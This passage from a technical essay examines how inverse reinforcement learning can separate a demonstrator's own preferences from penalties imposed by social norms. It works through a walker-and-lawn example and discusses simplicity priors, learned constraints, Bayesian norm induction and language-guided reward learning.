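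Penalties cannot be negative, so d is at least 1. If d is 1, the norm penalises two shortcuts by 2.386 each. If d is larger, it penalises all five, so the sparsest split has d = 1. To compare the lawn with the yard, the analyst had to know that the yard was norm-free. Here, they only need to assume that at least one of the five shortcuts is norm-free, and choosing the split with the fewest penalised shortcuts identifies which ones are.

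The answer is fragile because the most popular shortcut determines d. Suppose one of the norm-free shortcuts passes a coffee stand and is worth 1.5, so the walker takes it 82% of the time. Then d must be at least 1.5, and the sparsest split penalises the other four shortcuts, including two that no norm covers. The analyst would expect the walker to use those two more often once all norms ended, but the walker's use of them would not change.

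If a norm covers all five shortcuts, the sparsest split makes the opposite error and puts d too low. An unnoticed norm at the yard caused the same error.

### A small remainder is not a short list

Jang and colleagues treat whatever their chosen task features cannot explain as the constraint. They choose the task reward that gives the smallest KL divergence from the task-only policy to the full one, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and do not count penalties.

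If the walker passes each of the original five junctions equally often, this rule sets d to the average of the log-odds, about 0.05. The remainder favours the shortcut by 0.95 at the three norm-free junctions and opposes it by 1.43 at the other two. Writing this as a non-negative penalty means penalising the path at three junctions and the shortcut at two. Explaining as much as possible with the task reward therefore gives a norm that applies at all five junctions, and predicts that without a norm the walker would take the shortcuts 51% of the time instead of 73%.

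In Jang and colleagues' tests, the constraint had little overlap with the task features. In one task, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task features were the positions of the tray and the goal, which cannot represent tilt. From 32 demonstrations, the method learned a constraint that gave success rates of up to 89.1% in new settings. In a separate reaching task, its constraint was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the constraints from the other methods still contained much of the task. But choosing task features that leave out the constraint requires some idea of what the constraint is.

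### Few of what?

What "few" means depends on what is being counted. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time and compares two ways to keep them simple. One assumes that the reward changes as rarely as possible, and the other that the rewards at all times are weighted sums of as few features as possible.

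An exact algorithm finds the rewards with the fewest changes over time. It works backwards from the last time step for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain the behaviour. When that fails, it records a change and starts again from there. Minimising the number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix that holds the rewards for all time steps side by side. An approximation makes this efficient to compute.

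The number of features and the number of changes can differ widely. In one simulation, an agent is drawn to its home and to water, and the strength of each attraction drifts at each of 50 time steps. This takes only two features but 49 changes. Another simulation switches between six randomly generated rewards, so it has only five changes but would normally need six features. An analyst who assumes that the wrong count is small will look for a simple structure that the data don't have.

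Scarce data also cause Shehab and colleagues' algorithm to miss changes. It found all five when given either the exact policy or 8 million simulated trajectories, but on average it found only 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The algorithm accepts any reward that fits the data within sampling error, and when data are scarce, a history with fewer changes fits well enough. In Scobee and Sastry's method, scarce data instead produce false bans, because the method treats the absence of an action as evidence against it.

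Neither count separates a task reward from a penalty, because both apply to the total reward. They could still help if a norm began partway through the demonstrations. If the walker's tastes stayed the same, the total reward would change only when the norm began, and the difference between the rewards before and after would be the penalty, up to shaping.

### A room with two doors

Suppose a norm forbids everyone from entering a room of three by three cells, with one door on the west side and one on the east. The shortest way across the building runs through both doors. From the known reward alone, we would expect 91% of walks to go straight through the room, 8% to go round the outside, 0.5% to enter and leave by the west door, and 0.5% to enter and leave by the east door. In the demonstrations, every walk goes round the outside.

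Banning the cell just inside the west door removes 91.5% of the expected walks and explains nearly all the detours with one ban instead of nine. The cell inside the east door accounts for only 0.5 of the remaining 8.5 percentage points. Banning it would improve the fit by about 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the search stops.

A lower threshold would add the east door, but no threshold above zero and no amount of data would add the other seven cells. Every route to them passes through a door cell, so once both door cells are forbidden, banning the rest rules out no more routes. Some cells of the volunteers' obstacle were likewise left unmarked because other bans already kept people away.

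The learned bans predict every detour correctly until a third door opens on the north side. An agent that respects the single learned ban can then enter through the north door and leave through the east one, which the norm forbids. An agent that respects bans on both original door cells can still enter from the north to fetch something from the middle of the room.

If the norm were a finite penalty instead of a ban, the walker would sometimes enter. Their movements inside would then reveal the penalty on each cell, given a known reward and enough data.

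The choice of candidates can also prevent the error. If the list includes the feature "inside the room", banning it removes 92% of the expected walks, slightly more than banning a door cell does, so the greedy search picks the whole room at the first step. But the analyst must already have thought of rooms as things a norm might apply to, and whether a room should count as one item or nine depends on the language used to write the rules.

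*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal of this kind of regularisation as finding the fewest state–action pairs "critical for explaining the expert behaviors". The west door fits that description exactly, but a ban that is critical for explaining behaviour in one building can still poorly describe what the norm forbids.

### Places from which a violation is unavoidable

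Learned constraints can also cover too much. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains states where a violation has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which a violation is bound to follow, such as a car close to the tree and moving too fast to stop or turn.

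They prove that avoiding the failure set permits exactly the same policies as avoiding the tube, so the best policy is the same under both rules. A driver who never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it makes failure certain, and a driver who stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.

They then show which of the two a typical method recovers. Suppose a classifier compares the states an unconstrained agent visits with those the demonstrator visits. With soft-optimal choice and unlimited data, the unconstrained agent visits every state, and the demonstrator visits every state except those inside the tube. A perfect classifier therefore marks the whole tube as forbidden. This is another case of forbidding everything unseen, and unlimited data do not fix it here.

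Scobee and Sastry's method includes a version of the same step. If a ban leaves a state with no permitted action, the method also forbids any action certain to lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using demonstrations from about 200 start-goal combinations. They compared an agile car with one that had less than half as much control over its speed and steering. The learned constraints resembled each car's tube, which they computed separately. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that these methods seemed to recover the failure set in earlier studies because those studies used agile systems.

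When the penalties represent norms, the classifier can mark a place as forbidden although no norm forbids it. Suppose a bridge is closed to motor vehicles, and a narrow street of six cells leads only to the bridge. A lorry cannot turn round in the street, so its driver never enters. The classifier marks all seven cells as forbidden. Choosing the explanation with the fewest bans doesn't identify the bridge either, since a single ban on the bridge or on any one cell of the street explains the lorry's behaviour equally well. If the analyst applies the seven-cell constraint to a van that can turn round, the van will stop delivering to the houses on the street, even though it is allowed to go there.

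Qadri and colleagues work out how such mistakes depend on the vehicle the constraint was learned from and the vehicle it is applied to. A constraint learned from a very agile vehicle is close to the failure set, so it transfers well to a clumsier one. A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle makes an agile one too cautious. A moderately agile vehicle's constraint can also make a clumsy one too cautious, because it already contains a safety margin and the clumsy vehicle needs its own on top. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which also combines what the demonstrator cares about with how the environment works.

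As a remedy, they propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids, but they have not tested this. In the example, the van's records would include deliveries all along the street but no bridge crossings, leaving the bridge as the only forbidden cell.

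## What does it buy to prefer the simplest explanation?

Counting penalties treats a closed room of nine cells as nine bans, although one short rule, "nobody may enter the room", covers them all. An analyst can instead measure the length of each explanation. The usual way is to fix a language and give each explanation a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in that language. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so the analyst assumes that the truth is likely to have a short description.

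Tastes take up bits too, so a strange taste no longer explains everything for free, as it does when the analyst counts only penalties.

### Odds that more data cannot change

Suppose that, for the walker who crosses the lawn 20% of the time, "dislikes grass" takes 10 bits to describe and "values time but respects a norm against walking on grass" takes 14, with 4 for valuing time and 10 for the norm. The prior odds are then 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of the dislike. Both explanations predict that the walker will cross 20% of the time, so observing more walks doesn't change the odds. To predict the crossing rate after the norm ends, the analyst gives a weight of 94% to the dislike explanation, which predicts 20%, and 6% to the norm explanation, which predicts 73%. The combined prediction is about 23%.

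A simplicity prior normally matters less as data accumulate. Suppose the explanation "doesn't care which way to go" takes only 5 bits. It starts 32 to 1 ahead of "dislikes grass", but it predicts that the walker will cross half the time. If the walker crosses on two of the first ten walks, the explanation's lead falls to about 5 to 1. After six crossings in thirty walks, the odds are 10 to 1 against it.

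The strengths of tastes and norms also take bits to describe, and the number of decimal places needed grows with the data. But behaviour determines only d − k, so the analyst can keep d at a round number such as 1 and put the extra digits into k. Both descriptions then grow at the same rate, so the difference in their lengths stays constant.

The choice of language therefore decides the answer. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. In most problems the data eventually outweigh this constant, but here the data don't favour either explanation. If a park warden's language has a short word for respecting park rules, the norm explanation might take 8 bits instead of 14. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the norm, and more walks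 won't change those odds either.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is itself evidence of truth. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for that belief and asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. A more modest defence from learning theory is that simple hypotheses help people predict well from limited data. This is a reason to keep "doesn't care" until the data contradict it, but it can't help choose between two explanations that make the same predictions about the data. Manski would rather report every prediction that the data and credible assumptions allow, which for the lawn is the whole range from 20% to just under 100%.

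### When the demonstrator's rationality is also unknown

The best-known result on simplicity and preferences is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, without assuming soft-optimal choice. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The analyst knows the person's policy π exactly, and a planner–reward pair fits if p(R) = π. As a simplification, the policy always picks the same action in a given state.

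Three absurd pairs fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Wants exactly what they do at every moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst option |

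All three absurd pairs in the table are at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits. A few extra lines of code can run the shortest pair's planner on its reward to produce π, and a few more can turn π into any pair in the table.

A similar argument covers reversed rewards. If (p, R) fits, the analyst can flip the sign of the reward and add an instruction to the planner to flip it back. The new pair also fits and is nearly the same length, so the analyst can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

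Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair must contain detailed information about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. This shows that a sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If a person's actions come from a certain planner and reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may compute it from that pair. The absurd pairs would then be longer, but only by a few bits, and the reversed version of the sensible pair would still be about as short as the original.

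Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the result depends on the language. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and needs millions of digits for every other pair. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions described above take only short programs. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

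Other measures of simplicity don't single out the sensible pair either. Counting running time as part of complexity does not exclude the pair in which the person wants nothing, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would allow a mixture that uses one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

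### What carries over to a soft-optimal demonstrator

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns demonstrators whose rationality is unknown. Assuming soft-optimal choice fixes the planner, which removes much of the problem. A soft-optimal walker who wants nothing would cross the lawn half the time, and one with the reversed reward would cross it 80% of the time, so neither fits the demonstrations. But a walker who wants exactly what they do still fits, with log π as their reward, which is the trivial estimator again.

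The argument from short conversions works for splits as well as planners. A program of fixed length can read any split (r, k) and output (r − k, 0), which turns the norm into a taste. If the program is c bits long, the explanation without a norm is at most c bits longer than the true one. A simplicity prior can therefore favour a real norm over a taste by a factor of at most 2^c, but it can favour the taste by any amount if the norm takes long enough to describe.

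Another short program swaps the roles of the task reward r and the penalty k. For a constant C at least as large as the largest task reward, it replaces r with C − k and k with C − r. The total reward stays the same, and applying the swap again restores the original split. The shortest programs for the two splits must therefore have nearly the same length.

In the lawn example, this exchange turns the walker with d = 1 and k = 2.386 into one who dislikes the grass by 2.386 and faces a penalty of 1 for taking the slow path. Both walkers cross 20% of the time. Without any norms, the original walker would cross 73% of the time and the other 8%.

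An analyst could exclude log π by requiring the reward to be much easier to compute than the behaviour it explains. But r − k would pass this test whenever r and k did, because computing it takes only one more subtraction.

The analyst could also choose a language that cannot express these conversions. The restriction would then separate the norm from the taste, and simplicity would contribute little. In a later talk, Armstrong describes a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something it shouldn't. The programmer says the item obviously isn't clickbait and patches the "bug", but the patch adds the programmer's own values. An analyst who adjusts the language until the explanations look sensible adds their own values in much the same way.

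Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, seek the missing information in other data by training a model on behaviour paired with known rewards. The model learns to infer rewards even from very poor demonstrations. The method assumes that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. To apply it to norms, an analyst would need records of people whose task rewards and penalties were already known.

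### When several people share a norm

A simplicity prior is more useful if the data cover several people, and the analyst assumes that tastes are individual but the norm is shared. The description then has to state the norm only once, while it states each person's taste separately. With the same numbers of bits as before:

| Walkers who cross 20% of the time | Each dislikes grass | Each values time, with one shared norm | Odds |
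|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 14 bits | 16 to 1 for the dislike |
| 2 | 20 bits | 18 bits | 4 to 1 for the norm |
| 5 | 50 bits | 30 bits | About a million to 1 for the norm |

These odds depend on the language having no short way to say that everyone dislikes grass. If the lawn is muddy, everyone may well dislike it. Suppose the word "everyone" takes 3 bits. Then "everyone dislikes grass" takes 13 bits and "everyone values time but respects the norm" takes 17, so the odds return to 16 to 1 in favor of the dislike, regardless of the number of walkers.

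People seem to make a similar assumption when they infer norms. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models an actor who may follow a norm and a judge who may enforce it. Each has their own desires, but the same norm applies to both. In one scenario, a diner can return a tray or leave it on the table, and someone who sees the diner leave it can object or say nothing. A second scenario involves littering.

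Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States. Some rated how likely the norm was to exist and how it would affect behaviour. Tan and Ong used these ratings, rather than description lengths, to set the model's probabilities. The model then predicted what other participants would infer from the characters' actions. Participants thought the tray norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, but more likely again after the onlooker objected.

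Tan and Ong's preferred version of the model lets norms affect both desires and actions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgments. A version without norms did worse on littering, at 0.77, but matched it on trays, at 0.94. The tray scenario is therefore weak evidence that people need the idea of a norm to reach these judgments.

Much of this evidence would disappear if there were only one person to observe. When participants saw the actor comply, they became more confident both that the norm existed and that the actor wanted to comply. The objection came from an onlooker who had no part in the actor's choice.

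### Learning rules when desires are known

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applied the idea to simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. New apples grow more slowly when the river is polluted. Each possible norm is a rule in a small formal language, either a prohibition, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, or an obligation, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

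There are 68 candidate rules with up to three parameters. Each starts with a probability of 5%, whatever its length, so the limit on parameters is the only preference for simplicity. Other rule learners favour short rules more directly. In the Rational Rules model from psychology, a grammar generates rules at random, and a rule's prior is the probability of generating it, which is higher for short rules. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) draws on this model to learn clinical norms.

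For each candidate rule, Oldenburg and Tan's learner computes how an agent that wanted apples and obeyed the rule would behave, assuming soft-optimal choice. It then raises the probability of rules that predict the observed actions well. The model fixes the value of an apple at 1, the penalty for an action at 0.01 and the penalty for breaking a prohibition at 1. Only the rules are unknown, so when an agent leaves a neighbour's apples alone, a dislike of those apples is not among the explanations the learner compares.

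The learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the norms on average, whereas earlier methods without such a model needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real norms, and that share was just 6% when the agents followed a single norm.

Some of the false rules described situations that never arose. For example, regular cleaning kept the river at or below 55% pollution, so the learner never saw agents move when pollution was higher and concluded that they must not. A stronger preference for short rules might not help, since this rule has one condition and the real norm about other people's apples has two. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The learner updated its belief in each rule separately, so finding one good explanation didn't make it doubt the others.

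The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers had to pay their cleaners. Paying meant running after the cleaners, and farmers often failed to do it. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 40%.

Because the desires are known, one demonstrator could be enough in principle, just as knowing d at the lawn reveals k. In practice, fewer demonstrators meant slower learning. In another experiment, new agents gradually replaced old ones, and some newcomers had only one other agent in the same role to learn from. A prohibition on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this partly to their planning method, which made agents abandon half-finished obligations. If a single demonstrator's desires were also unknown, a taste could explain any behavior that a rule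 could.

### A norm with many exceptions

Exceptions make a norm longer to describe. Suppose a park bans walking on the grass but opens ten scattered lawns. A walker comes to a lawn 500 times and crosses only the ten open ones, three times each.

Rule learners usually allow for some noise. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses a version of the Rational Rules model in which, at one setting, each observation has about a 6% chance of contradicting the true rule. Adding an exception for an open lawn raises the probability of each crossing there from 6% to 94%, a gain of about 4 bits per crossing. If the exception takes 15 bits to state, three crossings don't justify it, because they gain only about 12. The best explanation is then a ban on all grass, with the 30 crossings treated as mistakes. The walker's apparent error rate, 30 in 500, matches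 the model's 6% noise rate.

The analyst would therefore record 30 violations by someone who committed none, and an agent that learned this ban would avoid ten lawns it was allowed to use. More data can correct the error, since a fourth crossing at each lawn would justify stating the exceptions.

More data can't help the analyst if a simple taste matches the exceptions. Suppose the ten open lawns happen to be the only ones that drain well. "Dislikes boggy grass" might take 15 bits, while the true explanation takes 164, of which 4 are for valuing time, 10 for the ban and 150 for the exceptions. If both predict the same behaviour, the taste stays 149 bits shorter however long the analyst watches. When the park opens the boggy lawns, the analyst expects the walker to stay off them, but the walker starts to cross. Even an analyst who knew the walker was following a norm would probably choose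 "keep off boggy grass", and would wrongly expect the walker to start crossing a closed lawn once the park had drained it.

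## What does it buy to be told the norm in words?

A sign at each closed lawn would keep the analyst from inferring a rule about boggy grass, but it shows only where the norm applies. The analyst still has to find out how large the penalty is and whether this walker heeds it.

### Support, size and influence

Oldenburg and Tan keep these apart in the reward function of their simulated agents. For a single norm, their penalty has the form

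k(s,a) = b × c × ν(s,a)

Here ν(s,a) is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives the support of the penalty. The size, c, is the penalty for a violation when someone is sure the norm is in force. The influence, b, is how strongly this demonstrator believes the norm is in force, from 0 to 1.

"Keep off the grass" gives only ν. Behaviour at the lawn still shows only that d − bc = −1.386. If a choice where the norm doesn't apply, such as the one in the paved yard, reveals that d = 1, then bc = 2.386, but the separate values of b and c remain unknown.

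The product bc is enough to predict what happens if the park lifts the norm, but not what happens if it puts up a bigger sign. If the walker is already certain that the norm is in force (b = 1), they will keep crossing 20% of the time despite the bigger sign. If b is 0.5, then c is 4.77, and a sign that removes all doubt cuts crossings to about 2%.

Knowing where the penalty applies still removes most of the ambiguity. If the penalty is the same wherever the sign applies, only 37 of the 180 open directions on the 36-cell grid remain, 36 from shaping and one for the size of the penalty.

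Words can also cover places the demonstrator never visits, such as the inside of the closed room, and leave out places the norm doesn't forbid, such as the street leading to the closed bridge.

The analyst can sometimes find the penalty's size without a norm-free choice. Suppose a shortcut's value is proportional to the minutes it saves, and two lawns have signs. Crossing the first lawn saves one minute, and the walker does it 20% of the time. Crossing the second saves two minutes, and the walker does it 40% of the time. The extra minute raises the log-odds of crossing by 0.98, so the first shortcut is worth 0.98 and the penalty is about 2.37. The calculation fails if the walker also likes or dislikes walking on grass.

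### From a sentence to a penalty feature

To use a sentence in the rank test, the analyst turns it into a predicate, a condition that is true or false of each step. Oldenburg and Tan write a prohibition as a set of actions and a forbidden result. For "keep off the grass", the actions are moves into a cell, and the forbidden result is that the cell contains grass. The predicate gives one column of the penalty matrix Ψ. If moves sometimes slip, each entry is the probability of breaking the norm, so a move along the path with a 2.5% chance of ending on the grass gets 0.025.

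Oldenburg and Tan write an obligation as a trigger, a required result and a deadline. Whether someone has broken it depends on what happened earlier, so the analyst has to extend the state with a countdown to the deadline before the penalty can take the form k(s,a).

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested how well a language model can do the translation. They gave GPT-4.1, by now an old model, 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on roads, and had it turn each into Prolog, a logic programming language. Their prompt makes the model first identify who must or must not do what, then describe the scene, including facts the rule leaves out, such as that the road has at least two lanes. The model writes the code after these steps.

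It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples got 12 right, or 11 when the rules were in a more regular form of English. With so few rules, these differences could easily be due to chance. TR2MTL, an earlier system from 2024, reached 73% on a similar task with GPT-4, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

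Code that runs may still express the wrong rule, so *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that a formula is equivalent to the one the user intended. Vague terms are also a problem. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, GPT-4.1 tended to write a predicate called "safe distance" with no number, which leaves the support undefined until somebody supplies the number.

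### Checking the translation against data

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, have a language model write the predicate as a short program, which they then test. The program must flag every one of up to 100 known violations and, to provide a safety margin, between 10% and 30% of the safe states. If the program fails, the language model gets the result and tries again.

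In one task, the written constraint was to stay at least 0.3 metres from a hazard. The first program used a threshold of 0.3 metres and flagged 2% of the safe states. The next used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the final version used 0.45. The extra 0.15 metres helps a robot avoid accidents, but an analyst who used this program to study a norm would wrongly count someone passing at 0.4 metres as a violator.

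In another task, the data corrected a mismatch between the rule and the recorded state. A walking robot had a clearly stated speed limit, but its records contained only its speed at the end of each step, which could be lower than its speed during the step. A program that set its threshold 5% below the limit therefore caught only 98 of the 100 violations.

Adding the full PROCO method to an existing algorithm lowered the average violation score on 17 simulated tasks from 10.70 to 0.60, but it also lowered the average task reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Without feedback on the programs, the average violation score was 1.45. All these tests used data with recorded task rewards, so they show that words can supply a missing cost function when the reward is known.

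*From Words to Safety* (2025) notes that robotics methods that use language usually turn the words into a reward, in which safety is at most a soft cost. The norm then becomes part of the total reward R instead of a separate cost function. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) comes closer to a split because its framework learns a reward and constraints as separate functions. But it also needs demonstrations of undesirable behaviour, which the analyst here doesn't have.

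### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses words to narrow down what a reward can depend on. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If a demonstration curves around the laptop, the demonstrator may want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves. The demonstrator also gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers in the state matter for that instruction.

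These marks form a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises

L + λ E Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where L measures how badly the reward fits the demonstrations, ℓ is the instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to number j. The weight λ sets how strongly training discourages the reward from responding to numbers marked as irrelevant. The method doesn't delete those numbers, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask.

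The simulated demonstrators liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, including the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. Hwang and colleagues trained the model on 40 of the 242 possible preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. A baseline given the same instructions but no masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to do as well. Deleting the masked numbers outright required up to 33% more demonstrations.

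They also collected 1,200 human demonstrations on a real arm. The gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with the learned reward than with the baseline, and 59% smaller when the masks were perfect.

Some instructions were vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". For these, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggested what the person meant. It was right 76% of the time. Clarifying the instructions made the masks more precise:

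| Instruction | Marked numbers that really mattered | Numbers that mattered and got marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

The method uses the shortest path in place of a known task reward. It assumes that someone with no special wish would take that path, so it attributes any detour to the instruction.

Masked IRL learns a single state-only reward for each instruction. If the instruction were "keep off the grass", the model would learn that grass matters, but its reward for standing on grass would combine the walker's own tastes with the norm. To separate the two, an analyst could let the penalty depend only on the features marked as relevant to the instruction, and the task reward only on the others. This would work with enough varied choices, but only by assuming that the walker has no preference about grass apart from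 the norm.

### QuickLAP

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines words with brief physical corrections. In its driving tests, a person momentarily takes the wheel of a simulated self-driving car and explains why. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as its speed and its distance from traffic cones, and the method updates the weights immediately.

Steering alone is ambiguous because it changes several features at once. Swerving away from a cone also moves the car off the centre of its lane, so a method that sees only the steering may conclude that the driver cares less about lane position. In QuickLAP, a language model reads the explanation along with the feature changes. It marks the relevant features, proposes a shift μ in each weight and states its confidence. Bayes' rule then gives, for each feature,

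new weight = old weight + (σ²Δ + μ)/(Λσ² + 1)

where Δ is how much the correction changed the feature. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident. Λ is the precision of the prior, which is very high for features the explanation doesn't concern, so their weights hardly move.

For example, suppose Λ is 1, a correction raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4, and the language model's proposed shift in the weight is 2. If σ² is 1, the weight rises by 1.2. It would rise by nearly 2 if the proposal were very certain (a very small σ²), and by about 0.4 if it were very uncertain.

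Abi Nader and colleagues compared QuickLAP with learning from steering alone, and with a version that uses words only to choose which weights to update. The table gives the error in the learned weights after four corrections:

| Driving scene | Steering alone | Words choose the features | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
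| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The wording mattered too. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 after "Be careful".

A version of QuickLAP that updated the weights from words alone did about as well as the full method in simulation, although its language model still received as input what the steering had changed. The words-only version did worse than the full method in a study with 15 non-expert drivers, who often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any one feature. The drivers preferred QuickLAP overall but didn't find it significantly easier to use.

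The error measure rescales the weights before comparing them, so it tests only their relative importance. An analyst who wants to know the size of a penalty needs the absolute scale.

QuickLAP also has only one weight for each feature. Abi Nader and colleagues note that a driver may slow down near a construction zone out of general caution, concern for the workers, or because they think there is a speed limit. The speed limit is a norm and the other two reasons are the driver's own concerns, but all three would change the same weight on speed. If the limit were lifted, the learned reward would still make the car slow down.

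Masked IRL and QuickLAP both learn preferences from language, but neither has a separate term for a norm. Their experiments don't test whether a method can split a task reward from a penalty.

### Vague scope and unstated exceptions

*Speaking of Language* (2026) discusses the standard legal puzzle of whether "no vehicles in the park" covers skateboards. Language models don't settle such questions consistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models applied a rule more leniently when given the full set of rules than when given that rule alone. Verdicts changed significantly for between 65% and 79% of the rules. The support an analyst gets from a language model may therefore depend on what else is in the prompt.

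In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reduced disagreement among a panel of models by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them. But the models may all agree on a reading of a rule that differs from the one walkers follow.

More demonstrations can help if they include the doubtful case. Suppose it isn't clear whether "grass" includes the verge beside a path. If cutting across the verge is worth the same as cutting through the paved yard, and the walker does each 73% of the time, then the penalty doesn't apply to the verge.

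Exceptions are harder to spot because the wording seems clear. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives the example of a staff member who uses an "emergency only" exit during a fire drill to evacuate a wheelchair user because the accessible route is blocked. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments about a ban on shoes meant to keep a floor clean. Participants judged cases such as someone walking in with brand-new shoes, and they considered both the rule's wording and its purpose.

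An analyst who misses an exception to a norm pools choices made when the norm applies with choices made when it doesn't. Suppose everyone understands that the lawn is open on market day, once a week. The walker crosses 73% of the time on market days and 20% on other days, or about 28% overall. If d = 1, the analyst infers a penalty of about 1.97, when it is really 2.39 on six days of the week and zero on market day. A longer record helps only if it shows which days are market days, because otherwise the analyst just estimates the wrong penalty more precisely.

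### A penalty on the wrong states

One of Zin and colleagues' rules concerned lanes for traffic going straight or turning left. The simpler prompt produced code with "and" instead of "or", which changes the lanes the rule applies to.

In the park, a sign on a fence between two lawns might read "No walking beyond this fence", and a faulty translation might penalise the near lawn instead of the far one. The walker crosses the near lawn 73% of the time and the far one 20%. An analyst using this translation, who knows from the yard that the near shortcut is worth 1, finds no penalty on the near lawn and attributes the 20% to a dislike of the far lawn. They conclude that the sign has no effect and expect no change when the park removes it, but crossings of the far lawn rise to 73%.

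The analyst can detect this error from the demonstrations by assuming that both shortcuts are worth the same. The far lawn, supposedly norm-free, then gives d = −1.386, so the penalty on the near lawn would have to be −2.386, which is impossible because penalties can't be negative. If the analyst lets the task reward differ between the lawns, the faulty translation fits perfectly, however many walks are recorded.

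### A rule that nobody follows

A sign may stay up long after people stop paying attention to it. If the walker ignores the sign and crosses the lawn 73% of the time, removing the sign won't change that rate. But an analyst who takes the sign at face value might assume a penalty of 2, infer that the shortcut is worth 3, and wrongly predict that crossings will rise to 95% when the sign comes down.

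Unlike more walks over the same lawn, walks through the yard can correct this. If the walker also takes an equally valuable shortcut through the yard 73% of the time, the penalty at the lawn is zero.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

Written rules leave out some norms, just as a schedule of fines leaves out disapproval. The analyst then counts those norms as part of the task reward. *SCENE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up hidden norms in group chats, gives the example of college friends who respond to bad news with jokes and find open sympathy awkward. An analyst who had only one friend's messages and no written rule might decide that this friend doesn't care about the others.

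A language model could suggest some unwritten norms, since people have described many of them. It has no such descriptions to draw on for the customs of one small group. Li and colleagues designed arbitrary community norms because earlier tests drew on existing social knowledge.

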